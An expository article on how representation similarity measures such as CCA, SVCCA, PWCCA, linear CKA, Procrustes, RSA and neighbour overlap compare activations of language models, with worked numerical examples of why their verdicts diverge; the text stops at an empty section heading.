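# Why measures of representation similarity disagree, and why they saturate on pairs of language models

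## How is the similarity of two networks' representations measured?

A neural network processes its input in a series of layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called activations. A layer's activations over a set of inputs are its representation of those inputs. To find out whether two networks have learned similar things, researchers run both on the same inputs, record the activations of one layer in each, and apply a similarity measure, which is a rule that turns the two recordings into one number. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) catalogues more than thirty such measures. It separates them from measures of functional similarity, which compare only the networks' outputs and so can miss internal differences.

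*Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (Morcos, Raghu and Bengio, 2018) used such scores to compare training runs. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) used them to test whether models converge on a common representation as they grow. *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models* (Klabunde, Ben Amor and colleagues, 2023) adds that they can also be used to judge whether findings about one language model carry over to another.

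*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is often mentioned alongside these measures, but it is a benchmark rather than a measure. Its six tests rank 24 existing similarity measures by how well they match known differences between networks.

### From sentences to two tables of numbers

To compare two language models, we can run the same 1,000 sentences through both and record the activations of one layer in each. If the smaller model's layer is 768 numbers wide and the larger model's is 4,096, this gives a 1,000 × 768 activation matrix $X$ and a 1,000 × 4,096 activation matrix $Y$. Each row corresponds to a sentence, and each column to a feature, meaning one position in the layer's list of numbers (many papers say "neuron"). Row 212 of $X$ and row 212 of $Y$ come from the same sentence, but only the rows are matched. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and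 Brbić, 2026) accordingly assumes only that the rows correspond, and allows the widths to differ. The paired inputs need not be identical. For example, Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models by pairing each image with its caption.

Researchers who record from "one layer" still have to choose where in the layer to record. Nearly all of today's language models are transformers, which keep a running vector, called the residual stream, for every token (a word or a piece of a word). Each layer reads that vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. A typical layer adds to it twice, once from an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and once from a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. Researchers can record the residual stream between layers or any intermediate result inside a block. *Transferring an analysis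 of human brain organization to language models* (2026) uses 11 sites in every layer, from the normalised input of the attention block to the last projection of the feed-forward block, so a model with 32 layers has 352 sites.

A similarity score for two models compares activations from a particular place in each, and the choice of place affects the score. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) studied image networks that add each block's output to a running total. They found that activations recorded after the addition were similar from layer to layer, while activations from inside the blocks were not.

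Tokenisers, the programs that cut text into tokens, differ between model families. A sentence may become 12 tokens in one model and 15 in another, so the rows no longer pair up. If both models share a tokeniser, researchers can give every token position its own row, as *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) does for transformers trained from different random starting points. Otherwise, they usually reduce each sentence to a single vector. Klabunde, Ben Amor and colleagues kept only the final token's vector, arguing that its role is much the same in every model because each uses it to predict what comes next. They also used fixed prompts instead of text generated by the models, since sampled text would differ from run to run. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, used mean pooling, which averages the vectors of all ordinary tokens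 in a sentence. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) keeps several matching rows per sentence by dividing the text into shared spans of bytes and averaging, within each model, the vectors of the tokens that overlap each span.

These choices change the score. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) found that averaging over the tokens a model had generated gave higher alignment than any single token did, on two quite different measures. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) had to exclude the first token of each text from the average in models that read from left to right. With that token included, practically any two words, even random pairs, had a cosine similarity of about 1.000, because one early token with very large activations dominated the average.

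### The shape of a cloud of points

The measures use two views of an activation matrix $X$. Its rows are 1,000 points, one per sentence, in a 768-dimensional space. Its columns are 768 profiles, each listing one feature's values over the 1,000 sentences. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) uses the columns and describes a layer as the subspace they span, which is the set of all weighted sums of the profiles.

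Nearly every measure starts with centring, which means subtracting each column's mean so that the points are centred on the origin. Without this step, an offset common to all sentences would enter every later product and make the two networks look related merely because both sets of points lie far from zero.

A centred cloud is rarely round. It usually stretches a long way in a few directions and hardly at all in the rest. The first principal direction is the line along which the points vary most, the second is the line at right angles to it along which they vary most among those that remain, and so on. The singular value decomposition finds them all at once:

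$$X = U_X \Sigma_X V_X^\top .$$

The columns of $V_X$ are the principal directions in the 768-dimensional feature space. The columns of $U_X$, written $u_X^1, u_X^2, \dots$, give the positions of the 1,000 sentences along those directions, with each column rescaled to unit length. The squared diagonal entries of $\Sigma_X$, written $\lambda_X^1, \lambda_X^2, \dots$, are proportional to the variance along each direction. We can compare $u_X^i$ with $u_Y^j$ directly because each contains one number for each of the same 1,000 sentences, even though the two models' principal directions lie in spaces of different dimension and can't be compared directly.

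A few directions may contain most of the information a network uses. When Raghu and colleagues restricted a 512-neuron layer of an image classifier to 25 well-chosen directions, without retraining, the classifier's accuracy barely changed.

The other object that most measures need is the Gram matrix, the table of inner products between all pairs of rows:

$$K = XX^\top, \qquad K_{ij} = \langle x_i, x_j\rangle .$$

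Entry $(i, j)$ of the Gram matrix is large when sentences $i$ and $j$ both lie far from the centre in the same direction. The matrix is useful because it is 1,000 by 1,000 for both models, whatever their widths. Kornblith and colleagues present their central idea as measuring how similar the inputs are to one another within each network, then comparing the two patterns of similarity. This way, nobody has to decide which feature of one network corresponds to which feature of the other.

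If the columns of $X$ are not yet centred, computing $\bar K = HKH$ gives the same Gram matrix as centring them first, where $H = I - \tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$ and $n$ is the number of rows. The Gram matrix also determines every distance in the cloud. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) writes the squared distance between inputs $i$ and $j$ as $D_{ij} = K_{ii} + K_{jj} - 2K_{ij}$. The Gram matrix therefore preserves the full shape of the cloud and loses only its orientation.

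### Which differences should not count

Two networks' activation matrices can't be compared by subtracting one from the other, even when the widths agree. Training doesn't fix the order of the features, so feature 17 in one network has no particular partner in the other. Two networks that differ only in their random starting weights may carry out the same computation with their features permuted or mixed differently. *Unraveling Syntax* gives this as the reason not to compare networks neuron by neuron. Raghu and colleagues demonstrated the problem by training two small networks on the same toy regression task and plotting the most active neurons of each. The curves looked unrelated, but after a suitable linear recombination of the neurons, the leading curves of the two networks were almost identical up to a change of sign.

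A usable measure therefore has to ignore some changes by construction. Such a change is an invariance of the measure. In symbols, a measure $s$ has an invariance to a class of matrices if

$$s(XA,\, YB) = s(X, Y)$$

for all $A$ and $B$ in that class. Three classes matter most, each containing the one before.

Reordering the features is the mildest. Here $A$ is a permutation matrix, which swaps columns and does nothing else.

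Rotations form a wider class, in which $A$ is any orthogonal matrix, meaning $A^\top A = I$. The class includes permutations and, despite the name, reflections. Rotating the cloud can change every entry of the activation matrix, but it preserves all lengths, angles and distances between inputs. It also leaves the Gram matrix unchanged, since $(XA)(XA)^\top = XX^\top$.

The widest class is all invertible linear maps, which can also stretch the cloud in one direction, flatten it in another or shear it, as long as no direction collapses to nothing. These maps can change the distances between points. Kornblith and colleagues point out that a measure which ignores both rotations and the rescaling of single features must ignore every invertible linear map, because any such map is a rotation, then a rescaling of the axes, then another rotation.

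Researchers disagree about which of these transformations a measure should ignore. Raghu and colleagues favoured ignoring the widest class, because a network usually passes a layer's activations through another linear map. If someone replaced $X$ by $XA$ and the next layer's weights $W$ by $A^{-1}W$, the product would still be $XW$ and the network would behave identically, so in their view the score should not change either.

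Kornblith and colleagues gave three replies. The first is a theorem that a measure with the widest invariance gives the same result for every full-rank representation whose width is at least the number of inputs. In the running example, $Y$ has 4,096 columns and only 1,000 rows, so unless its columns are highly redundant, any centred list of 1,000 numbers, including each column of $X$, is a weighted sum of them. A measure of this kind then reports a perfect match, and would still do so if a completely different small model replaced the first. The second reply is that stretching a representation affects training, because gradient descent learns first along the directions of largest variance. The third is empirical. Networks trained from different starting points develop similar large principal directions, so a measure that discards the sizes of the directions loses something the networks share.

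The theorem no longer applies when there are more inputs than features, for example with 100,000 token positions as rows and a width of 4,096. The other two replies still hold, and they are why most later work settles for invariance to rotation. There is also a separate argument for this invariance in the residual stream. Klabunde, Ben Amor and colleagues note that the stream has no privileged basis, meaning there is no reason for its individual features to have special meaning, because one could rotate it by applying the same rotation to the weights that write into it. The argument is weaker inside a feed-forward block, where a nonlinear function acts on each feature separately, so a rotation generally changes what the network computes.

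Centring the activations removes any constant shift, and most measures also divide by the activations' overall size, so multiplying them all by the same number doesn't change the score. Seven measures are common in this literature, and they differ in which of the three larger changes affect the score.

| Measure | What it compares | Reordering | Rotation | Any invertible map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
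| CCA | subspaces that the features span | ignored | ignored | ignored |
| SVCCA | the same, without low-variance directions | ignored | ignored | only if the retained subspace stays the same |
| PWCCA | the same as CCA, with weights taken from one network | ignored | ignored for the other network only | ignored for the other network only |
| Linear CKA | centred Gram matrices | ignored | ignored | counts |
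| Procrustes | clouds of points after the best rotation | ignored | ignored | counts |
| RSA | tables of pairwise distances | ignored | depends on the distance | counts |
| Neighbour overlap | lists of nearest neighbours | ignored | ignored | counts |

### Canonical correlations: CCA, SVCCA and PWCCA

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is a classical statistical method for relating two sets of variables. Form a weighted sum of the features of $X$ and another of the features of $Y$, and choose the weights $w$ and $v$ so that the two resulting profiles over the 1,000 sentences correlate as strongly as possible:

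$$\rho_1 = \max_{w,\,v}\ \operatorname{corr}(Xw,\, Yv).$$

Then do it again, with the condition that each new profile be uncorrelated with those already found for the same network, and continue until the narrower network has no directions left. For the two models above this gives 768 canonical correlations, each between 0 and 1. The score is their mean or the mean of their squares,

$$\bar\rho_{\mathrm{CCA}} = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\rho_i, \qquad R^2_{\mathrm{CCA}} = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\rho_i^2,$$

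where $p$ is the smaller width.

In practice, one can compute the canonical correlations without a step-by-step search. As Morcos and colleagues set out, one first whitens each cloud, rescaling it so that it has the same variance in every direction, and then takes a singular value decomposition of the covariances between the two whitened sets of features. The singular values are the canonical correlations. Whitening also provides the invariance, because it undoes any stretching or shearing by an invertible map and leaves only a rotation, which doesn't affect the singular values.

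The price is that a direction with almost no variance counts for as much as the largest one. Raghu and colleagues took most low-variance directions to be noise, and their singular vector CCA (SVCCA) removes them before the comparison. For each network, keep only as many principal directions as it takes to explain a fixed share of the variance, usually 99%; call the reduced matrices $\tilde X$ and $\tilde Y$. Then run CCA on those:

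$$\mathrm{SVCCA}(X,Y) = \bar\rho_{\mathrm{CCA}}(\tilde X, \tilde Y).$$

This makes the score less invariant. Rotation still has no effect, but an invertible map that stretches a small direction can move it above the 99% cutoff and another direction below it, which changes the score.

Morcos and colleagues accepted the diagnosis and preferred another cure. They compared layers during training with the same layers at the end, and saw that many canonical correlations kept changing long after the network's performance had settled. From this they inferred that performance does not depend on those directions. (That is an inference from timing; it would be stronger with a test of what happens when one deletes them.) Their projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) keeps every direction and replaces the plain mean with a weighted one:

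$$\mathrm{PWCCA}(X,Y) = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i \rho_i}{\sum_i \alpha_i}, \qquad \alpha_i = \sum_j \left|\langle h_i, x_j\rangle\right| .$$

Here $h_i$ is the $i$-th canonical profile of the first network, scaled to unit length, and $x_j$ is the profile of its $j$-th feature. A canonical direction gets a large weight if it accounts for much of the activity of the first network's features. On synthetic data with a known mixture of shared signal and unshared noise, the plain mean fell quickly as the noise took up more dimensions. SVCCA was less affected, and the projection-weighted mean hardly changed.

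Since the weights come from $X$ alone, exchanging the two networks can change the result. For the same reason, PWCCA is invariant to rotating or stretching $Y$, but rotating $X$ changes the sum of absolute values in $\alpha_i$. According to the formula, reordering the features has no effect, because a sum over features is the same in any order, although Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues list PWCCA as sensitive to feature order.

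### Linear CKA, and CCA in the same form

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) works from the Gram matrices. A kernel is a function that scores how similar two inputs are; linear CKA uses the plain inner product. Kornblith and colleagues also tried a kernel that emphasises nearby points, found similar results in most of their experiments, and made the linear version their default. With $\bar K$ and $\bar L$ for the centred Gram matrices of the two networks,

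$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\langle \bar K, \bar L\rangle}{\|\bar K\|_F\,\|\bar L\|_F},$$

where $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ multiplies the two tables entry by entry and adds everything up, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. In words: write each table out as one long list of a million numbers and take the cosine of the angle between the two lists. The result is 1 if the tables are proportional. It cannot fall below 0, because of the kind of tables Gram matrices are.

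The same quantity has a second reading. For centred $X$ and $Y$,

$$\langle XX^\top, YY^\top\rangle = \|Y^\top X\|_F^2 .$$

The left side of the equation measures the agreement between two tables of sentence-to-sentence similarity. The right side is the sum of squared inner products between every feature of one network and every feature of the other. Comparing similarity patterns, without matching any features, is therefore equivalent to comparing every pair of features across the two networks. The right side can also need much less memory. With a million token positions as rows, a Gram matrix would have a trillion entries, whereas the table of feature products for the example models has about three million.

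Rotation leaves CKA unchanged because it leaves the Gram matrices unchanged, and the denominator cancels any overall scaling. Stretching one direction does alter the score. How much it does so becomes plain once CCA and CKA stand in the same form, which is perhaps the most useful thing in the paper by Kornblith and colleagues. In terms of the principal profiles $u$ and the variances $\lambda$,

$$R^2_{\mathrm{CCA}} = \frac{1}{p}\sum_i\sum_j \langle u_X^i, u_Y^j\rangle^2,$$

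$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_i\sum_j \lambda_X^i\,\lambda_Y^j\,\langle u_X^i, u_Y^j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\lambda_X^i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j (\lambda_Y^j)^2}} .$$

CCA and CKA both sum the squared overlap $\langle u_X^i, u_Y^j\rangle^2$ over all pairs of principal directions, one from each network. Because the profiles are centred and have unit length, this overlap is the squared correlation between the sentences' positions along direction $i$ in one network and their positions along direction $j$ in the other. CCA adds up the overlaps as they are, while CKA first multiplies each one by the variances of the two directions. If the leading direction has nine times the variance of the second in both networks, an overlap between the two leading directions counts 81 times as much in CKA as an equal overlap between the two second directions, whereas the two count equally in CCA.

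The two variants of CCA also weight directions. SVCCA gives each direction a weight of one or zero according to the 99% cut-off. PWCCA uses graded weights, but takes them from only one of the two networks. CKA applies its weights to both networks symmetrically and needs no matrix decomposition. Nothing singles out the product of variances as the correct weight, and Kornblith and colleagues leave open whether another weight would suit some purposes better. They also describe a regularised form of CCA which, with suitable normalisation, changes gradually from CCA to CKA as the regularisation increases.

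### Procrustes

The two sets of points can also be laid directly on top of each other. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) describes the Procrustes distance, for centred responses of equal width, as the smallest Euclidean distance that remains after rotating and reflecting one set onto the other:

$$d(X,Y) = \min_{Q^\top Q = I}\|XQ - Y\|_F = \sqrt{\|X\|_F^2 + \|Y\|_F^2 - 2\,\|X^\top Y\|_*}\; .$$

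The symbol $\|\cdot\|_*$ stands for the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. The minimum in the middle requires the two matrices to have equal widths. When they don't, a common remedy is to pad the narrower matrix with columns of zeros (3,328 of them in the running example), as Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025) do in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*. The expression on the right needs no padding, because $X^\top Y$ is defined for any pair of widths.

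In this raw form the distance depends on the overall size of the activations, and it has no fixed upper limit. Klabunde, Ben Amor and colleagues found such scores hard to interpret: when all pairs of models come out about equally far apart, it is unclear whether they are all alike or all different. Dividing by the sizes solves this and gives a score from 0 to 1,

$$\frac{\|X^\top Y\|_*}{\|X\|_F\,\|Y\|_F},$$

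which is the cosine of an angle. *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* (2023) explains it as the angle left between two vectors once rotations and reflections are out of the way. The literature also knows the score as normalised Bures similarity. Readers have to check which version a paper reports, since the distance is 0 for a perfect match and the normalised score is 1. Wu, Saha and colleagues do neither and report how well the individual features correlate after the rotation, on inputs they had held back when fitting it.

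Procrustes and CKA both use the singular values of $X^\top Y$. Procrustes adds them up, while the numerator of CKA adds up their squares, which gives the largest more weight. Procrustes also defines a metric space, as *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) notes, while CKA in its usual form does not. Procrustes distances therefore obey the triangle inequality, so if model A is close to B and B is close to C, A cannot be far from C. This matters for sorting models into families or drawing a map of them.

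### RSA and neighbour overlap

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) came to machine learning from neuroscience, where researchers wanted to compare brain recordings with each other and with models. For each network, compute a distance between every pair of inputs. For 1,000 sentences that makes 499,500 distances. Then correlate the two lists:

$$\mathrm{RSA}(X,Y) = \operatorname{corr}\big(\{D^X_{ij}\}_{i<j},\ \{D^Y_{ij}\}_{i<j}\big).$$

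The score is high if pairs of sentences that lie far apart in one network also lie far apart in the other. It is computed without fitting a rotation or any other map between the two feature spaces.

RSA is a family of measures, because it leaves open the choice of both distance and correlation. Wu and Khosla, comparing 16 language models, defined the distance between two sentences as one minus the Pearson correlation of their pooled vectors. They then compared the models' lists of distances by Spearman correlation, which uses only the rank order of the distances. Wu, Saha and colleagues used Pearson correlation at both steps. They also call RSA invariant to rotation, which is true for Euclidean distance but not for the distance they use. Computing the Pearson correlation between two sentence vectors involves subtracting each vector's average over all features, and a rotation can change that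 average. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues assume the correlation distance in their table, so they list RSA as sensitive to rotation.

RSA becomes linear CKA if it uses squared Euclidean distances, centres each distance table by rows and columns, and compares the tables by their cosine. Centring removes the terms $K_{ii}$ and $K_{jj}$ from the formula for $D_{ij}$ and leaves the centred Gram matrix times minus two. The cosine between two such tables is linear CKA. So when ordinary RSA and CKA disagree on a pair of networks, the causes are the choice of distance, the centring and the use of ranks.

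Neighbour overlap, also called mutual k-NN, discards most of this information on purpose. For each sentence, list the $k$ sentences nearest to it in the first network, do the same in the second, and count how many appear on both lists. With $S_i$ for sentence $i$'s list in the first network and $T_i$ for its list in the second,

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|S_1\cap T_1| + |S_2\cap T_2| + \dots + |S_n\cap T_n|}{nk}\, .$$

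If $k = 10$ and a sentence's two lists have four sentences in common, that sentence scores 0.4, and the overall score is the average over all 1,000 sentences. Some papers instead use Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of matches by the number of different sentences across both lists. The same four matches then give 4/16, or 0.25.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) stresses that the score depends only on which inputs are neighbours, not on how far apart they are. Rotation and uniform scaling do not affect the score because they preserve the order of the distances. Any other distortion that preserves every input's $k$ nearest neighbours also leaves the score unchanged, even if it moves distant groups of sentences to new positions. Stretching a single direction usually changes the neighbour lists.

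All seven measures can return a value between 0 and 1 (RSA can also go negative), but scores from different measures can't be compared directly. Wu and Khosla warn that an RSA score of 0.5 and a neighbour overlap of 0.3 do not mean that two models agree better about distant sentences than about close ones, because a correlation over half a million distances and a share of common neighbours are on different scales. To compare agreement about close and distant sentences, they use one formula, a weighted version of RSA, and change only how much the nearby pairs count.

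## Why can two measures give opposite verdicts on the same activations?

Consider two artificial representations, $X$ and $Y$, of the same 1,000 inputs, simple enough that we can work out every score by hand. Each is a centred cloud of points with ten principal directions. One direction, with singular value 10, is common to both and splits the inputs into two groups of 500. The other nine have singular value 1, and the inputs' positions along them are random and uncorrelated between $X$ and $Y$, so the two representations share only the coarse division into two groups. Linear CKA for this pair is 0.999, while the mean canonical correlation is 0.1.

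### Five scores for one pair

For CKA we need the squared singular values: 100 for the shared direction and 1 for each of the others. The only overlap between a direction of $X$ and a direction of $Y$ is the one between the shared directions, and it equals 1. So

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{100 \cdot 100 \cdot 1}{\sqrt{100^2 + 9}\,\sqrt{100^2 + 9}} = \frac{10{,}000}{10{,}009} \approx 0.999 .$$

The nine unrelated directions add only 9 to the denominator. The score measures whether the largest similarities and dissimilarities between inputs match, and here they match.

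For Procrustes, $X^\top Y$ has a single non-zero singular value, $10 \cdot 10 = 100$. Each cloud has a squared size of $100 + 9 = 109$, so the normalised score is $100/109 \approx 0.92$. This score measures how well the whole clouds coincide after the best rotation, and small directions count for more in it than in CKA.

CCA first whitens both clouds, which makes all ten directions equally large. One canonical correlation is then 1 and the other nine are 0. Their mean, 0.1, is the proportion of directions the two networks share, regardless of how large those directions were before whitening.

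Neighbour overlap depends only on whether the same inputs lie closest together, and by this measure the pair is barely better than chance. Along the shared direction, the inputs sit at $\pm 10/\sqrt{1000}$, or about $\pm 0.32$, so crossing from one half to the other adds 0.4 to a squared distance. The nine other directions together add about $2 \cdot 9/1000 = 0.018$. An input's ten nearest neighbours therefore all come from the 499 other inputs in its own half, and the unrelated directions alone determine which ten. Two independent lists of ten out of 499 share $10 \cdot 10/499 \approx 0.2$ inputs on average, so the overlap is about 0.02. For two completely unrelated representations, it would be 0.01, the chance level $k/(n-1)$ that *From Plato to Aristotle* derives.

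The RSA score depends on which correlation is used. With squared Euclidean distances and Pearson correlation, it is about 0.998, because nearly all the variation in distance comes from whether the two inputs in a pair are on opposite sides of the division. With Spearman correlation, it is 0.75. Pairs on opposite sides fill the upper half of the distance ranking in both networks, but the order within each half in one network is unrelated to the order in the other. Which half a pair falls in accounts for three quarters of the variance in ranks.

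### Weighting by variance

We can see how much of the disagreement comes from the size of the shared direction by replacing its singular value of 10 with $s$ and keeping everything else fixed. CKA becomes $s^4/(s^4+9)$ and Procrustes becomes $s^2/(s^2+9)$, while mean CCA stays at 1/10.

| Singular value of the shared direction | Linear CKA | Procrustes | Mean CCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
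| 2 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.92 | 0.10 |

When all directions are equally large, the three measures agree. A shared direction three times as large as the others is enough to raise CKA to 0.9. In transformers, a few outlying activations can make that ratio much larger.

The verdicts also reverse if the networks share the nine small directions but the large direction divides the inputs differently in each, with no correlation between the two divisions. CKA is then $9/10{,}009$, or 0.0009, Procrustes is $9/109$, or 0.08, and mean CCA is 0.9. Neighbour overlap is a little under one half, because the shared directions now determine which inputs are close, but the large direction limits an input's neighbours to a different half of the data in each network. Kornblith and colleagues object to CCA for a related reason, which is that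 it gives the same score to networks that match only in large directions as to networks that match only in equally many small ones.

SVCCA is meant to fix this by dropping the small directions before the comparison. In the original example, the shared direction accounts for 100/109, or 91.7%, of the variance. The usual 99% threshold keeps nine of the ten directions in each network and raises the score only from 0.10 to $1/9$, or 0.11. On the same activations, a 95% threshold keeps five directions and gives 0.2, a 92% threshold keeps two and gives 0.5, and a 90% threshold keeps only the shared direction and gives 1.0. In the reversed example, a 90% threshold would delete everything the networks have in common.

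So truncation helps if the shared directions are the large ones and the threshold falls just below them, but nobody can tell whether this is the case from either network alone. Kornblith and colleagues tried a range of thresholds on a small image network, and none revealed the correspondence between layers of separately trained copies.

### What an invariance discards

Kornblith and colleagues' theorem, that a measure which ignores every invertible linear map becomes useless once a layer has at least as many features as there are inputs, has a short proof. Let $X$ and $Y$ be any two activation matrices with $n$ rows, $p \ge n$ columns and full rank. Add $p - n$ rows to $X$ that span the directions its own rows leave out, which makes it an invertible square matrix $X'$. Do the same to $Y$ to get $Y'$. Then

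$$A = X'^{-1}Y' \quad\text{is invertible, and}\quad XA = Y .$$

A measure that is unchanged by invertible maps therefore gives $X$ and $Y$ the same score against any third representation $Z$. Since $X$ and $Y$ were arbitrary, the score contains no information about what either network learned.

For CCA, that common score is 1. Suppose we record the ten-direction representations on only eleven inputs. Centred lists of eleven numbers form a ten-dimensional space, and barring coincidences both representations fill it. All ten canonical correlations are then 1, so mean CCA rises from 0.1 to 1.0 even though the networks haven't changed. Using more inputs fixes this, but Kornblith and colleagues point out that some convolutional networks have more neurons in a layer than there are training images. They say it would be odd for a comparison to need more data than the training did.

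They make a similar case against mutual information, a measure of statistical dependence that is unchanged by any invertible transformation, including nonlinear ones. If every layer of a network is invertible, the mutual information between any two layers equals the entropy of the input, so it is the same for every pair.

Another objection applies regardless of the number of inputs. Batch normalisation, a common step in image networks that recentres and rescales each feature, applies an invertible linear map and changes the network's behaviour. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) cites this as a reason to doubt that a measure should ignore such maps. The argument for CCA holds only for maps that the next layer's weights undo, and a score computed from one layer's activations doesn't account for those weights.

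Training can also produce regular patterns in the sizes of features. In translation transformers that Kornblith and colleagues trained, CKA showed an alternation between attention and feed-forward sublayers when computed after a step that rescales each feature separately. The pattern recurred across networks. CCA could not show it because CCA scores are, by construction, identical before and after that step.

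Measures that are invariant to rotation can also miss differences in what individual neurons do. A rotation can turn a layer in which each neuron responds to one kind of input into one in which every neuron responds a little to everything, without changing CKA, Procrustes or RSA with Euclidean distances. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues tested a change of this kind in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026). They trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, half of them with an extra training term that pushed hidden neurons to specialise in single digits. Over 20 training runs of each kind, accuracy stayed at about 98.5%. CKA averaged 0.976 with and without the extra term, and RSA and Procrustes showed no significant difference either. But a score for how the neurons are grouped by their responses fell from 0.96 to 0.50. Testing whether two networks divide the work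 among their neurons in the same way requires a measure that is not invariant to rotation, or one that treats the columns of the activation matrix as points and compares the resulting clouds, as Bertram and colleagues did.

### Large distances and small ones

In the ten-direction example, CKA and neighbour overlap differ because CKA depends mainly on the large distances between inputs, while neighbour overlap depends on the small ones. The large distances come from the division into halves, which is the same in both networks. The small distances come from the unrelated directions, so the neighbour lists match at close to chance level. CKA is still 0.999 because the differences between the networks are tiny compared with the overall spread.

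One might expect that if two networks agreed on the order of all distances, from the closest pair of inputs to the most distant, then every measure would be high. *From Plato to Aristotle* proves that this is false for CKA. The proof starts from the Gram matrix $K$ of distinct vectors of unit length and replaces each entry:

$$K_{ij} \;\longrightarrow\; e^{\beta (K_{ij} - 1)}, \qquad \beta > 0 .$$

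The new table is again the Gram matrix of some set of unit-length vectors. The exponential is increasing, so any pair of inputs that was closer than another pair still is. The neighbour lists are therefore unchanged for every $k$, and RSA with Euclidean distances and Spearman correlation is exactly 1.

CKA between the old and new tables depends on $\beta$. For small $\beta$ the exponential is almost a straight line and CKA is close to 1. As $\beta$ grows, the entries off the diagonal shrink towards zero, so all the inputs end up almost equally far from one another, with only minute differences left to preserve the order. CKA then tends to

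$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{n-1}} ,$$

where $d$ is the effective dimension of the original cloud, the squared sum of its variances divided by the sum of their squares. (It is roughly the number of directions that matter; for the ten-direction example it is 1.2.) With 1,000 inputs and an effective dimension of 10, the limit is 0.10. Points that are all equally far apart spread out evenly over 999 dimensions, and a cloud confined to about ten of them has little in common with that arrangement.

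CKA falls when the distances in one network are a curved function of the distances in the other, and when they scatter around that curve. The two reductions approximately add when both are small. The effect of scatter on CKA depends on its size relative to the overall spread of distances. Neighbour overlap is unaffected by any increasing curve and changes only when scatter moves inputs into or out of the neighbour lists.

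Training can produce the curve. *From Plato to Aristotle* analyses a simplified model of contrastive learning, in which a network learns to place inputs that occur together close to each other. With enough data, two standard training objectives lead to the same order of distances but to different geometries. If the first objective gives a squared distance $D$, the second gives $2(1 - e^{-D/2t})$, where $t$ is a constant called the temperature. At $t = 0.1$, squared distances of 0.1 and 1 become 0.79 and 1.99, so a tenfold ratio shrinks to about 2.5. As the amount of data grows, CKA between the two geometries tends to a limit below 1. The theorem covers only this idealised model, and experiments on trained networks outside its assumptions contradicted several of the paper's theoretical predictions. It does show that two networks can learn the same relation among their inputs and still have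 a low CKA because their objectives differ.

### Which scores constrain which

Linear CKA and normalised Procrustes both equal 1 exactly when the two centred Gram matrices are proportional. All distances then agree up to a common factor, so the neighbour lists are identical, and each network's activations are an exact linear function of the other's. But neither identical neighbour lists nor an exact linear relation guarantees a score of 1 on CKA or Procrustes. The exponential example has identical neighbour lists and a low CKA.

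Scores just short of 1 need more care. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, a mathematical work on comparing artificial networks with brains, prove that a high linear CKA forces a good Procrustes fit. After the best rotation and one overall rescaling, the squared misfit between the clouds is at most

$$\sqrt{2r\,(1 - \mathrm{CKA})}\;\|\bar L\|_F ,$$

where $\bar L$ is the centred Gram matrix of the network being fitted and $r$ is the rank of the difference between the two Gram matrices once they have the same overall size. Linear prediction must then work as well, because a rotation with rescaling is one of the linear maps that a regression can choose from.

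The ten-direction example reaches this limit exactly. Its Gram matrices differ in 18 directions, nine from each network, and the formula's limit on the squared misfit is 18. The actual squared misfit is $109 + 109 - 2 \cdot 100 = 18$, about a sixth of the size of either cloud. Regression fits better, explaining 100/109 of the variance, because it can shrink the directions it fails to predict.

The factor $r$ matters a lot in wide networks. If we give each network 400 unrelated directions instead of nine, CKA is still $10{,}000/10{,}400$, or 0.96. But Procrustes falls to $100/500$, or 0.2, and a linear map from one network to the other explains only 20% of the variance. When many small directions differ, CKA therefore has to be much closer to one than 0.96 to ensure that a linear map can predict most of the other network's variance.

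A good linear fit, on the other hand, guarantees nothing about CKA. Yamins and Nayebi prove this with two networks that each use the same two uncorrelated, equally large features. The first network has $M$ copies of feature one and a single copy of feature two, and the second network has the reverse. Each divides its outgoing weights among the copies, so the two compute exactly the same function. Either one's activations predict the other's perfectly, and yet

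$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{2M}{M^2 + 1},$$

which is 0.20 for ten copies and 0.02 for a hundred. Copying a feature has the same effect on the Gram matrix as enlarging it, so this is variance weighting again, in a case where the variance reflects only redundancy.

The counterexample concerns linear prediction, but Procrustes distance has a partial guarantee in the reverse direction. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* proves that a small Procrustes distance implies a small distance between suitably scaled Gram matrices. The converse holds only if the matrices differ in few dimensions, and the paper concludes that Procrustes is the stricter notion of difference.

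That holds for the distances, but not for every pair of normalised scores. If two networks share 400 directions of variance 1 and each also has one unshared direction of variance 40, their Procrustes score is $400/440$, or 0.91. CKA squares the variances, so their CKA score is $400/(400 + 1{,}600)$, or 0.2. Procrustes can therefore be high while CKA is low when two networks agree on many small directions and differ in one large direction.

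### Scores as averages over linear readouts

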